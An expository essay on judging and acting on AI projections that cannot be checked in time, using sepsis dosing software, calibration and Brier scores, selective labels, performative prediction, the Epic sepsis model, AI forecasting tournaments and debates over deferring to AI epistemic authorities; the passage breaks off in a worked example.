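# Acting on AI projections that cannot be checked: judgement, dissent and accountability

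## What makes a machine projection impossible to check

An advisory system is software that recommends or predicts while a person keeps the formal power to decide. Some American judges see a computed risk that a defendant will reoffend. Child-welfare caseworkers see risk scores for families, and doctors see warnings that a patient is about to get worse. These people usually have to act before anyone can tell whether the output was right, and sometimes nobody can ever tell.

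Suppose a doctor in intensive care is treating a patient with sepsis, a condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. The patient's blood pressure has fallen. Intravenous fluid can raise it, and so can vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. But surplus fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. A screen by the bed shows a dose of each for the next few hours, but the doctor already had a different dose in mind.

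Nobody knows the best dose for this patient. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), the current international guidance, set a target for blood pressure and suggest at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours. For patients whose circulation is still poor after that, the panel accepts either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy and rates the evidence as low certainty. Practice varies accordingly. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians given the same simulated patients chose widely different doses before seeing any machine advice.

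*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses old hospital records to recommend doses for sepsis patients. Every four hours, the software reads a summary of the patient containing 20 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and treatment so far. A language model trained to imitate clinicians' past decisions proposes candidates from 25 combinations of five vasopressor levels and five fluid levels. A second model, trained on how earlier patients' stays ended, ranks the candidates by estimated long-term value, favouring those on which its two internal estimates agree. The software recommends the top candidate. Such systems are still experimental. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the sepsis treatment recommenders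 it reviews has entered practice, and attributes this to concerns about bias and a poor fit with how experts decide.

The doctor sees a projection, which is a claim about what will happen or what would happen if someone took a certain action, usually given as a probability or an estimate. "This patient has a 30% risk of dying" is a projection about what will happen. A recommended dose implies that this patient would do better on that dose than on the alternatives. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, a study of dosing during surgery, makes the same distinction between models that predict an outcome and models that estimate what an action would do.

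Ideally the doctor would verify the recommendation, which means establishing, in time to affect the decision, that this particular output is correct. Without verification, the doctor has three choices. The doctor can rely on the output, which here means acting on it. The doctor can refuse it and give the dose originally planned. Or the doctor can delay and gather evidence by repeating a blood test, raising the patient's legs to see whether the circulation responds, or calling a senior colleague. Delay has a downside, since the SCCM guidelines call for treatment to begin immediately. The choices are also not always distinct. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of responses to sepsis dose advice, clinicians sometimes relied on a recommendation only in part or only under certain conditions.

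### Opacity

The usual complaint is that such software is a black box. Philosophers call this epistemic opacity, and many start from Paul Humphreys's definition, in which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for believing its result.

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) treats a computation as a justification, a chain of steps that leads to a conclusion, and calls it opaque when a user cannot access or survey those steps. The user may lack access because the machine produces and discards the steps too fast for anyone to get at them. Even with a complete log, the user may be unable to survey the steps, that is, to check all of them in a finite time. Opacity is relative to the user, so a trivial program in machine code is not opaque to someone who knows the processor's circuits. Most processes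 in computational science are opaque to every human being, because nobody has the time or the mental capacity to go through them.

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016, and Doboszewski and Elder (2026) use her distinction in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. A company or a state may keep a model's workings secret, the user may lack the technical skill to read them, or the model may be so large and complex that skill does not help. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending, is opaque because its owner keeps it private, though its documentation suggests that the model itself is simple enough to follow. Disclosure would solve that problem, but it would do little to make a large neural network understandable. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, points out that anyone with the file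 can read every weight in such a network (the numbers that training adjusts, sometimes billions of them) and still not know what rule they add up to.

### Opaque outputs that people can check, and open ones that they cannot

Users can often check whether an output is right even when the system is opaque, meaning that they cannot see how it produced the output. The table gives one example of each combination of opacity and verifiability.

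| | The user can check the output in time | The user cannot check the output in time |
|---|---|---|
| The steps are open to the user | A fluid volume worked out from body weight | A population projection for 2060 from a published formula |
| The steps are opaque to the user | A neural network's proof, run through a formal proof-checker | A sepsis dose from a model that learned from hospital records |

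The fluid volume is plain multiplication. At 30 millilitres per kilogram, a patient of 70 kilograms gets 2,100 millilitres, and anyone can redo the sum. (Whether 2,100 millilitres is best for the patient is a different claim, and belongs in the right-hand column.)

Demographers who project a population to 2060 start from today's numbers by age, then apply assumed rates of birth, death and migration for each year. A reader with the spreadsheet can confirm that every calculation is correct, but this doesn't make the assumed rates any more certain. The birth rate for 2045 is a guess, and nobody can compare the projected total with the real one until 2060.

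People can sometimes check an answer without knowing how a machine produced it. Few drivers know how a navigation app searches for a route, but they can use a map and road signs to check whether it leads to the right town. Duede and Davey (2024) make a similar argument about mathematics in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. Suppose an opaque network writes a proof in a suitably structured form, but the proof is too long for any human to read. A separate program then checks it line by line, using ordinary rules of proof-checking, and mathematicians understand how this program works. If the proof passes, Duede and Davey argue, mathematicians know the theorem, even if they can't tell how the network came up with the proof.

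Whether an output can be checked depends heavily on its form. Duede and Davey also imagine a network that answers only yes or no when asked whether four colours are enough to colour a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. It has never been wrong in testing. A mathematician then runs it on the 1,834 graphs behind the famous computer proof of the four colour theorem, and it answers yes to all of them. The network gives no reasoning to inspect, so the mathematician can rely only on the test results. If it had printed an actual colouring for each graph, a few lines of code could have confirmed every one.

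An output can also be checkable when its subject is out of reach. Astronomers reconstruct images of black holes from sparse radio data, which many different images would fit. Doboszewski and Elder still think that astronomers can trust opaque machine learning for this task, provided that other methods independently check the result. Where such checks exist, they see little need for explainable models.

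Duede argues that opacity is a problem when someone relies on the output itself as a claim. In one of his cases, a network learned to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometry, with about 78% accuracy where chance would give 25%. Mathematicians used this result to form a conjecture, which they then justified by other means, so the network no longer mattered. A doctor who gives a dose recommended by a model acts on the output without any such separate justification.

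### The obstacles to verification

The sepsis dose can run into all four of the obstacles below, which is why it makes a hard case.

1. No correct answer exists yet. A reoffending score may cover the next two years, and the judge has to rule today. In sepsis it is not even clear what would count as the answer. Trials do show that some strategies go with lower mortality than others, so some decisions really are better, but as Sivaraman and colleagues put it, a human decision-maker cannot necessarily know which at the time. Nor would the patient's survival vindicate this afternoon's dose. The patient receives many doses, each changes the conditions for the next, and Pei and colleagues therefore treat benefit as a property of the whole course of treatment.

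2. A single outcome does not refute a probability. Suppose one system puts a patient's risk of death at 10% and a rival system puts it at 30%. If the patient dies, the death was three times as likely on the rival's figure, which is some evidence for the rival and nowhere near a refutation of the lower estimate. If the patient lives, the evidence favours the lower estimate by 0.90 to 0.70, a ratio of about 1.3. Only a forecast of 0% or 100% can turn out flatly wrong about one patient.

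3. The action taken removes the test. A doctor who gives one dose never sees what the other would have done. Hospital records have the same gap, and Pei and colleagues warn of a consequence for software that simply picks the treatment with the highest estimated value. It drifts towards treatments that doctors rarely gave to comparable patients, where the estimates are extrapolations and the records cannot correct them.

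4. The user lacks the expertise or the time. A junior doctor may not notice a dose that a consultant would query, and the consultant may have several other patients who cannot wait. Unlike the other obstacles, this one depends on who is asking. A different user or a longer deadline could remove it.

The doctor can still catch some bad outputs, because ruling an output out is easier than confirming it. Recognising a tenfold overdose, for example, does not require a clinical trial. Clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* dismissed some recommendations as nonsensical given the patient's state, and one remarked, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI".

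This check compares a recommendation with normal practice, but developers build these systems in the hope of improving on normal practice. An odd recommendation may therefore be a mistake or an improvement. Festor and colleagues use the term "mysterious oracle dilemma" for advice that leads to better outcomes on average but is occasionally worse, and that comes without the context that would help a user tell which it is. A doctor who rejects every unfamiliar recommendation will avoid the system's most extreme errors but will also get almost no benefit from it.

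### What better explanations could remove

Explanations can help when the obstacle is a lack of expertise or time. If the display lists the measurements that weighed most in a recommendation, the doctor may spot that one of them is out of date, or that the list leaves out a leaking heart valve. This check is fast, and it catches errors in what went into the projection.

An explanation does not remove the other obstacles: the outcome has not happened yet, there is only one patient, and no one can observe what the untried dose would have done. Some explanations are also projections. Festor and colleagues included four kinds of explanation in their simulated display, and one was the change in short-term mortality that the system predicted from the new dose. A doctor who cannot verify the dose cannot verify that figure either. Even if an explanation let the doctor survey every step, the sepsis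 dose would move up only one row in the table, to the same row as the population projection for 2060.

Readers can also mistake a fluent justification, written together with a recommendation, for evidence of benefit, as Pei and colleagues note. In their design, a separate language model writes the rationale only after the dose is fixed, so the text cannot influence the choice. This seems a sensible precaution, but it means that the rationale, which sets out the patient data for the doctor to review, does not record how the ranking model arrived at its order.

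### Comparison with a human expert

If the doctor calls a senior colleague instead, the colleague's advice may be no easier to verify than the software's output. The colleague does not know the patient's best dose either, and nobody can inspect the steps in another person's reasoning. Festor et al. observe that the reasons people give after a decision can also be black boxes.

The doctor can ask the colleague whether the leaking valve changes the advice, and the colleague can go to the bedside and notice something that no field in the record captures. A colleague who gives careless advice can lose their reputation, and an employer, a licensing body or a court can sanction them. Software has no reputation to protect, although the company that sells it does. These risks are a reason to expect effort and honesty from the colleague, but a weaker reason to expect accuracy, since an expert who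 fears blame may choose the conventional dose because it is the easiest to defend.

A doctor can now ask a language model follow-up questions, as they would a human adviser. But the replies are more outputs from the same sort of source, and they need checking too.

Duede and Davey use the philosopher Tyler Burge's case of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can follow. On this view, listeners do not come to know a theorem from the genius as they would from a proof, because they cannot check the reasoning. Listeners can still have an inductive reason to believe the theorem if the genius has been right often enough before.

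## What a track record can and cannot show

A doctor who cannot check today's projection can still look at how earlier ones turned out. A single outcome cannot refute a probability, so the doctor has to compare groups of projections with what happened to the patients they covered.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, among patients it gives a 10% risk of death, about 10% die. It discriminates well if it gives higher risks to patients who die than to those who live. Researchers usually measure discrimination by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who lived, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking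 gives 1.

The Brier score is sensitive to both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In the invented example below, three systems score the same 100 patients, of whom 20 die. Twelve of the 20 visibly sicker patients die, as do eight of the other 80.

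| | Risk given to the 20 sicker patients | Risk given to the other 80 | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| System B | 60% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| System C | 90% | 40% | 0.75 | 0.21 |

System A is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding whom to treat first. System C ranks the patients exactly as well as System B does, but it exaggerates every risk so badly that its Brier score is worse than A's. A standard decomposition, which *Foresight Arena* (2026) applies to AI forecasting agents, separates these faults:

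Brier score = base-rate variance + calibration error − resolution

The base-rate variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for all three systems. Resolution measures how far the death rates in the forecast groups lie from the overall rate, and it takes 0.04 off the scores of B and C. Calibration error adds 0.09 to C's score. A hospital could repair C by relabelling its 90% forecasts as 60% and its 40% forecasts as 10%, but it could not repair A this way.

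A low Brier score can mean very little. If an event happens 1% of the time, software that always predicts 1% scores about 0.01 without distinguishing between any two cases. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tests language models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and compares each model with a forecast that ignores the content of the questions. A hospital can ask a vendor to compare its software with the same kind of forecast.

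### How many resolved cases a test needs

Suppose a system gives a group of patients a 10% risk of death and a doctor suspects that the true risk is 20%. The number of resolved cases (cases with a known outcome) that the doctor needs is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

where $p_0$ is the stated risk and $p_1$ the suspected one. If the doctor accepts a 5% chance of a false accusation (one-sided) and wants an 80% chance of catching a real error, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 and $z_\beta$ is 0.842. The formula, which is a normal approximation, then gives 69 cases. Among 69 patients the doctor should expect about 7 deaths if the system is right and about 14 if the doctor is right. Chance blurs both numbers, and the dividing line falls at about 11.

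Telling a 1% risk from a 2% risk takes about 790 cases, and telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 8,000. At the lower rate, each of these samples would contain about eight events on average. The number of events in a record therefore matters more than the number of forecasts. A vendor who cites a million forecasts of something that happened twice has given almost no evidence about whether the risk is a given figure or double that.

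A large hospital may collect 790 low-risk patients within weeks, but someone who forecasts a rare disaster once a year would need 790 years to collect as many forecasts. The difference between 1% and 2% still matters a great deal for planning, because a constant risk of 1% a year means a 22% chance of at least one disaster over 25 years, and 2% a year means a 40% chance.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Sixty-nine patients from the same influenza wave may all be sicker than usual for the same reason, so they carry less information than 69 patients from different seasons. Forecasters of rare events can make up for the shortage of cases by pooling forecasts on different subjects. Someone who has given a 1% probability to each of 790 different events has a testable record. But pooling tests the forecaster's skill across all those subjects, and a user who cares about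 only one has to assume that the skill applies there too.

### Outcomes that the decision hides

Even a very large track record can mislead if the decisions determined which outcomes it includes. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and bail is the usual example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a defendant released on bail may appear for trial, fail to appear or commit another crime. Detained defendants can do none of these, so the data on them lack the outcomes that the risk score should predict.

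Suppose a court releases 70 of 100 defendants and 14 of those 70 reoffend, an observed rate of 20%. Anywhere from none to all of the other 30 might have reoffended if released, so the rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 14% to 44%, and more data of the same kind will never narrow that range.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on records of released defendants estimates how likely reoffending is among people whom earlier judges were willing to release, whereas a judge needs to know how likely this defendant is to reoffend. If earlier judges detained people because of something absent from the file, such as a threat made in court, the people they released will tend to be safer than detained people with identical files. A risk score learned from the released group will then be too low for the detained group.

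Researchers can make up for the missing outcomes by assuming that the file contains everything relevant to the decision and that every type of defendant had some chance of release. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that assumptions like these make an exact evaluation possible. If the judge knew more than the algorithm did, the paper can offer only bounds, and only for certain ways of counting errors. Child welfare has the same problem. According to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), some outcomes, such as a child's placement in foster care, are observed only for families that the agency decided to investigate.

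### Projections that change what they predict

A projection can also alter the outcome by which people later judge it. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem its mathematical form. Write $D(\theta)$ for the cases and outcomes that arise once people act on a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the loss, the penalty for error. A model is performatively stable if

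$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Once people use the model, no other model would fit the resulting data better. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes this as optimality that the resulting data cannot refute. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish it from performative optimality, where a model has the lowest loss when each candidate is tested on the data its own use would produce.

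A self-fulfilling projection can be stable and still lead to terrible outcomes. For example, a model might give patients with a certain brain injury a 95% risk of death. If doctors respond by withdrawing life support and about 95% of the patients die, the model is very well calibrated, and retraining it on the hospital's new records gives the same figure. This would be true even if half of these patients would have lived with full treatment. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) warns that stability can guarantee nothing about a model's performance. In one of its constructed examples, the methods that search for stable models settle on the model with the highest loss.

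A forecast can also be self-defeating. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and later seems to have been wrong because the measures worked.

A warning can distort a forecaster's record by prompting precautions that change the outcome. Suppose a district's hospitals have a 40% chance of overflowing in a bad winter if nobody issues a warning, and each percentage point of announced risk prompts enough precautions to lower that chance by half a point. A forecaster who announces 27% will see overflows in about 27% of such winters and be perfectly calibrated. One who announces 40% will see them in only 20% and look like an alarmist, even though more people got a bed. Announcing 32.5% gives the best expected Brier score, 0.189, compared with 0.196 for 27% and 0.200 for 40%, so ranking the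 three forecasters by score would put the most useful one last.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that in medicine the purpose of predicting a disease is often to prevent it, and that accuracy and influence can be separate aims.

### The Epic sepsis model

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes performativity as a distribution shift caused by the model's own deployment. Distribution shift means that the cases in the record differ from the cases the system is now used on. It can also happen without any feedback from the model, for example when the system is moved to another hospital.

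Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, released a model in 2018 that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Several outside research groups then tested it on patients at other health systems and found that it was poor at distinguishing patients who developed sepsis from those who did not, and that its risk estimates did not match actual sepsis rates well. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the area under the curve, a measure of how well the model distinguishes the two groups, ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

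*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several causes besides the change of hospital. The company had checked the model against nonclinical outcome labels. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so to that extent the software was warning staff about something they had noticed.

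Epic released a second version in 2022, built on a different type of model that each hospital could tune to its own past patients. The company reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, with the old version running silently in the background.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
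| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version did better at every site, but at least 74% of its flags at that threshold were false alarms. The threshold also varied, from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a nurse who moved between the two would have to relearn what a score of 30 means. The test left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic suppresses scores at that stage. This exclusion removed 30% of all sepsis cases at one site.

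By Epic's own count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version as of August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still ran the first.

In this test, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection when staff took a culture and gave repeated antibiotics. An alert may prompt staff to do both, so it can help produce the label that is later used to count it as correct. The label also required signs of organ dysfunction, which limits this effect.

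### AI forecasters in 2026

General forecasting avoids some of these problems. If the question is whether a company will file for a stock market listing by March, people will learn the answer whatever the forecast was, and the forecast seldom affects it. Tournaments of such questions now provide the best-documented track record of AI systems predicting uncertain future events.

It matters that the tests are live, because a language model may have read about an event that was over before its training ended. Developers who test on old questions often struggle to keep such information out. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from the forecasting platform Metaculus, is sceptical of claims, based on tests with old questions, that AI matches top human forecasters.

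Metaculus runs FutureEval, in which bots and a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answer the same questions without seeing each other's forecasts. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring season, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the summer season. Metaculus also runs the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports the Cup's September result. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments. The institute published its latest comparison in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026).

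| Contest | Horizon | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureEval, spring | Up to about four months | Ten Pros, 99 shared questions | Bot team at −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37) |
| FutureEval, summer | Up to about four months | Ten Pros | Bot team at −0.26 (p = 0.935) |
| Metaculus Cup, summer | About four months | Open entry, hundreds of entrants | AIs first, second and fifth |
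| ForecastBench, July | Resolved questions mostly short-range | Superforecasters' answers from 2024 | Top AI statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.41) |

In the FutureEval rows, zero means the bots and Pros did equally well, and a negative number means the Pros did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bot team scored −20.03, with an interval of −28.63 to −11.41. That interval doesn't overlap with the one for spring 2026, so the bots' improvement is very probably real. It is unclear who leads now. Metaculus says the spring result doesn't show a tie, because 99 questions are too few to establish that the gap is zero. Individual Pros also did better than the team scores suggest. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer.

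Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, has also criticised the ForecastBench result. In *Not So Fast* (2026), it objects that the human answers date from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated them. The institute concedes that its comparison grows less reliable with time and plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

ForecastBench takes half of its questions from prediction markets and shows entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), recalculated the scores from the public data and found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price. After correction for the number of tests, none demonstrably beat it. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50. With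 the price they scored 68.1, but copying it unchanged would have given them 70.9. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, and the best AI system did somewhat better than the prices. Much of the apparent AI track record on these questions is therefore the market's, which is of little use to someone with a question that no market covers.

The Cup victory is the most eye-catching result but probably the weakest evidence, since the entrants were not necessarily the best human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI firms, likens recent tournament results to exhibition matches but concludes that AI forecasters are now close to skilled humans. That seems a fair reading of the tournaments as a whole.

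### From months to decades

This record gives a decision-maker good reason to use the best AI forecasters on similar questions, meaning ones that are precisely worded, settled within months, and answerable from public information. It gives much weaker support for using them on questions less like these.

Even a small change in the type of question can affect how well a model forecasts. In *WorldCup Arena* (2026), six leading language models forecast every match of the 2026 football World Cup before kickoff. They did 20 to 44 points better on questions about the tournament as a whole than on single matches, although the teams and the news were the same. Anyone who had seen only the tournament results would have expected too much of the match forecasts.

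Tournaments also contain few conditional questions, which concern what an action would do. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Newer systems may have improved, but the institute is still preparing its benchmark for this. The same essay reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. Some experts see this as a single correlated mistake, which would count as one or two failures rather than dozens. Either way, a forecaster with a good average record can be wrong about a whole subject.

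For projections over decades, AI systems have no record at all. A 25-year forecast from 2026 resolves in 2051, and by then its developers will have replaced the system many times. (The same happens on shorter scales, since each new version of a product starts a new record, as Epic's did.)

The best evidence that anyone can forecast so far ahead comes from human forecasters. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a companion article, reports that over 25 years specialists reached an AUROC of 0.97 on nuclear proliferation and generalists 0.89. Border changes were harder to forecast, with an AUROC of 0.86 on the easiest task, the five-year forecasts.

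These numbers are impressive, but the researchers chose questions that gave forecasters a reasonable chance. The variables had to change slowly, with 5% to 25% of cases changing over 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues remark that it took no genius to see a greater risk in Pakistan than in Ireland, and they list small samples, a flawed probability scale and rushed forecasters among the study's weaknesses. AUROC also measures only ranking. A forecaster could rank Pakistan above Ireland every time and still be far off on both probabilities, like System C in the table of patients.

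A user considering a projection for 2050 can take an AI system's short-range success as a sign that it gathers information well and handles probabilities sensibly. Both skills help at any range. But success on four-month questions, however many, doesn't show whether the system understands what will drive change over 25 years.

### Partial remedies

An organisation can hold out a small random share of cases to learn from them. If it hides the score from staff in those cases, it can see what happens when the projection influences nobody. If it randomises the decision itself, for instance by releasing some borderline defendants at random, it sees outcomes that it would otherwise miss. But some people then get a decision that their judge or doctor would not have chosen. Nobody would accept random release for defendants who look dangerous, so the new data cover only borderline cases. Collecting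 enough outcomes is also slow. With 5% of cases held out, the 69 outcomes needed to tell a 10% rate from a 20% rate require 1,380 eligible cases, and the 790 needed to tell 1% from 2% require 15,800.

Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges then release some people whom strict judges would have detained, and researchers can use the difference to estimate how such people behave when released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reviews several studies that do this. Researchers cannot use the method to learn about defendants whom every judge detains.

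Forecasters with views about the century can also answer questions that resolve in two or three years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked such questions in a 2022 tournament on long-term risks to humanity, which had 169 participants. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025, and that superforecasters and subject experts had done about equally well on them, which gives no reason to prefer either group's view of the long run. Short-range questions help most when the rival views also disagree about the near future, and people have to write down that disagreement before the answers arrive.

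**Consistency checks.** Related forecasts constrain one another, so anyone can check their consistency today. If the yearly risk $f$ is constant and the years are independent, the risk over $T$ years is $1-(1-f)^T$. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. By the same rule, a forecaster who puts an event at 20% within 5 years should say 36% for 10 years and 67% for 25. Answers of 20%, 40% and 100% rise too steeply. Someone who starts at 50% and says 60% for both later dates has barely considered the extra time, unless they can explain why the danger should fall. A user can run a similar check on an advisory system by asking for a patient's risk of death within 30 days and within 90. If the 30-day figure is higher, at least one of the figures is wrong. Passing these checks proves much less than failing them, because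 forecasts can be consistent with one another even when they are wrong by a factor of ten.

**Independent audit.** Outside researchers exposed the weakness of Epic's first model, and Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the second model on its own patients. Dominus could recalculate ForecastBench's results because the institute publishes its code and forecasts. An auditor can correct a choice of cases or measure that makes a track record look better than it is, but usually has the same outcome data as everyone else. If the court never released a certain type of defendant, the auditor also has no data on what such defendants do after release.

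Audits of long-range projections also depend on what people wrote down at the start. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked into historical long-range forecasts and found that imprecise wording often makes them hard to score. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check decades later if the agency that measured the variable has stopped measuring it.

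## When it is rational to defer to an opaque system

Suppose the software in intensive care has a better track record than the doctor on patients like this one. Nobody can check today's output in time, and the doctor disagrees with it. Should the doctor's opinion affect the decision at all?

A simple argument for deferring to an opaque system is that if it is right more often than a doctor, the doctor's opinion will on average do harm whenever it changes the final answer. A doctor who follows the system in nine cases out of ten and personal judgement in the tenth will be less accurate than one who always follows the system, unless the doctor chooses the tenth case well.

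### Preemption

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski built a general thesis on this argument in 2012, borrowing from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. If an epistemic authority (roughly, someone better placed to find the truth on some subject) believes a claim p, that fact "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". Philosophers call this preemption. A person who preempts sets their own reasons aside instead of weighing them against the authority's verdict.

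Popowicz explains in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice* why giving one's own view even a little weight alongside an authority's is supposed to do harm. Suppose an authority's confidence in a claim is 0.78, and a layperson leans the other way. If the layperson mixes the two views, the result will be below 0.78. By assumption, the authority is more likely to have the right level of confidence, so the layperson has moved away from the best estimate available.

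In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that some AI systems qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities" because they are demonstrably more reliable than their users in some domain. AI preemptionism is the view that the output of such a system should replace the user's own reasons. Lange rejects this view, although he thinks the argument for it looks even stronger than the equivalent argument for human experts, since a narrow AI system doesn't get tired and its accuracy can improve faster than a person gains experience.

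The 0.78 argument works only if the authority has already taken account of everything the layperson knows. In that case, a layperson who adjusts the estimate counts the same evidence twice. But if the layperson knows something the authority doesn't, 0.78 is only the best estimate without that fact. Popowicz contrasts a non-physicist who asks Peter Higgs about subatomic particles and has nothing to add with a patient who asks a doctor for a diagnosis and has felt symptoms the doctor has not. A doctor who uses software is often in the same position as that patient, because the doctor has examined someone for whom the software has only the record.

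### Lange's objections and the preemptionist's replies

Lange raises three objections to preemption, all familiar from the debate about human authorities, and argues that AI makes each one stronger.

The first risk is uncritical deference. Authorities can miss reasons that a non-expert has. When a system is opaque and has an impressive record, users may assume that its output already reflects those reasons. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient has a leaking heart valve may assume that the software's projection accounts for it.

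Deference can also entrench error, because people who have learned to trust the wrong authorities will stay misled if they set aside their own doubts. Lange thinks AI systems are especially hard to escape, because they can shape what users see and show no hesitation or self-doubt. The second reason is too sweeping, since many systems display a confidence level and language models can produce what looks like reasoning. But users can't always tell whether such signs mean anything.

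Lange's last objection is that people who defer to an opaque system lose their own grounds for a judgement. A human expert can often give a layperson new reasons to replace the old ones, but a doctor who replaces her own clinical argument with the system's output gets a conclusion without any reasons for it.

Lange proposes a total evidence view instead, on which the output is one weighty reason that the user combines with their own. In practice, the user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference under any of four conditions:

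1. **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the system's validated domain, as when a hospital uses software tested on adults for a child.
2. **Undermined reliability.** There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. **Conflicting authority.** A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
4. **Novel evidence.** The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, such as the leaking valve.

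A preemptionist can accept the first three, because they concern whether the system is an authority on this question, and preemption only replaces reasons about the question itself. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, whom Lange cites, defend a version of preemption in which the authority's verdict discredits the layperson's own judgement, which is the source of the layperson's reasons. On this version, the layperson can still look into the authority's record.

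This reply also answers much of the entrenchment objection. It is weaker when the system influences its own record, as Epic's sepsis alerts may do.

Zagzebski responds to the worry about the loss of grounds by arguing that people sometimes have to choose between having more true beliefs and having beliefs that reflect all their reasons, and that truth should come first. This is persuasive for a patient who needs the right dose, but less so for a junior doctor, who also needs to learn how to choose one. A user can also act on an output without believing it. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment*, which assumes a preemptionist account, notes that people can rely on experts without believing them on their authority. A doctor might give the recommended dose while still thinking that another was better.

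That leaves novel evidence as the main point of dispute. A preemptionist can object that almost any doctor who disagrees with the software can find some fact missing from the record. Lange doesn't say how strong such a fact has to be. When none of his conditions applies, he too has the user defer, so in most cases a user should act the same way under either view.

### A disagreement in numbers

An invented example shows how strong the fact has to be. The question is whether a patient has a bacterial infection, and half of such patients do. The system is right 90% of the time and the doctor 70%, each equally accurate on infected and uninfected patients. Their errors are independent, which means that the doctor is no more likely to go wrong where the system does. Out of 100 cases, we should expect:

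| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 63 | 27 |
| System wrong | 7 | 3 |

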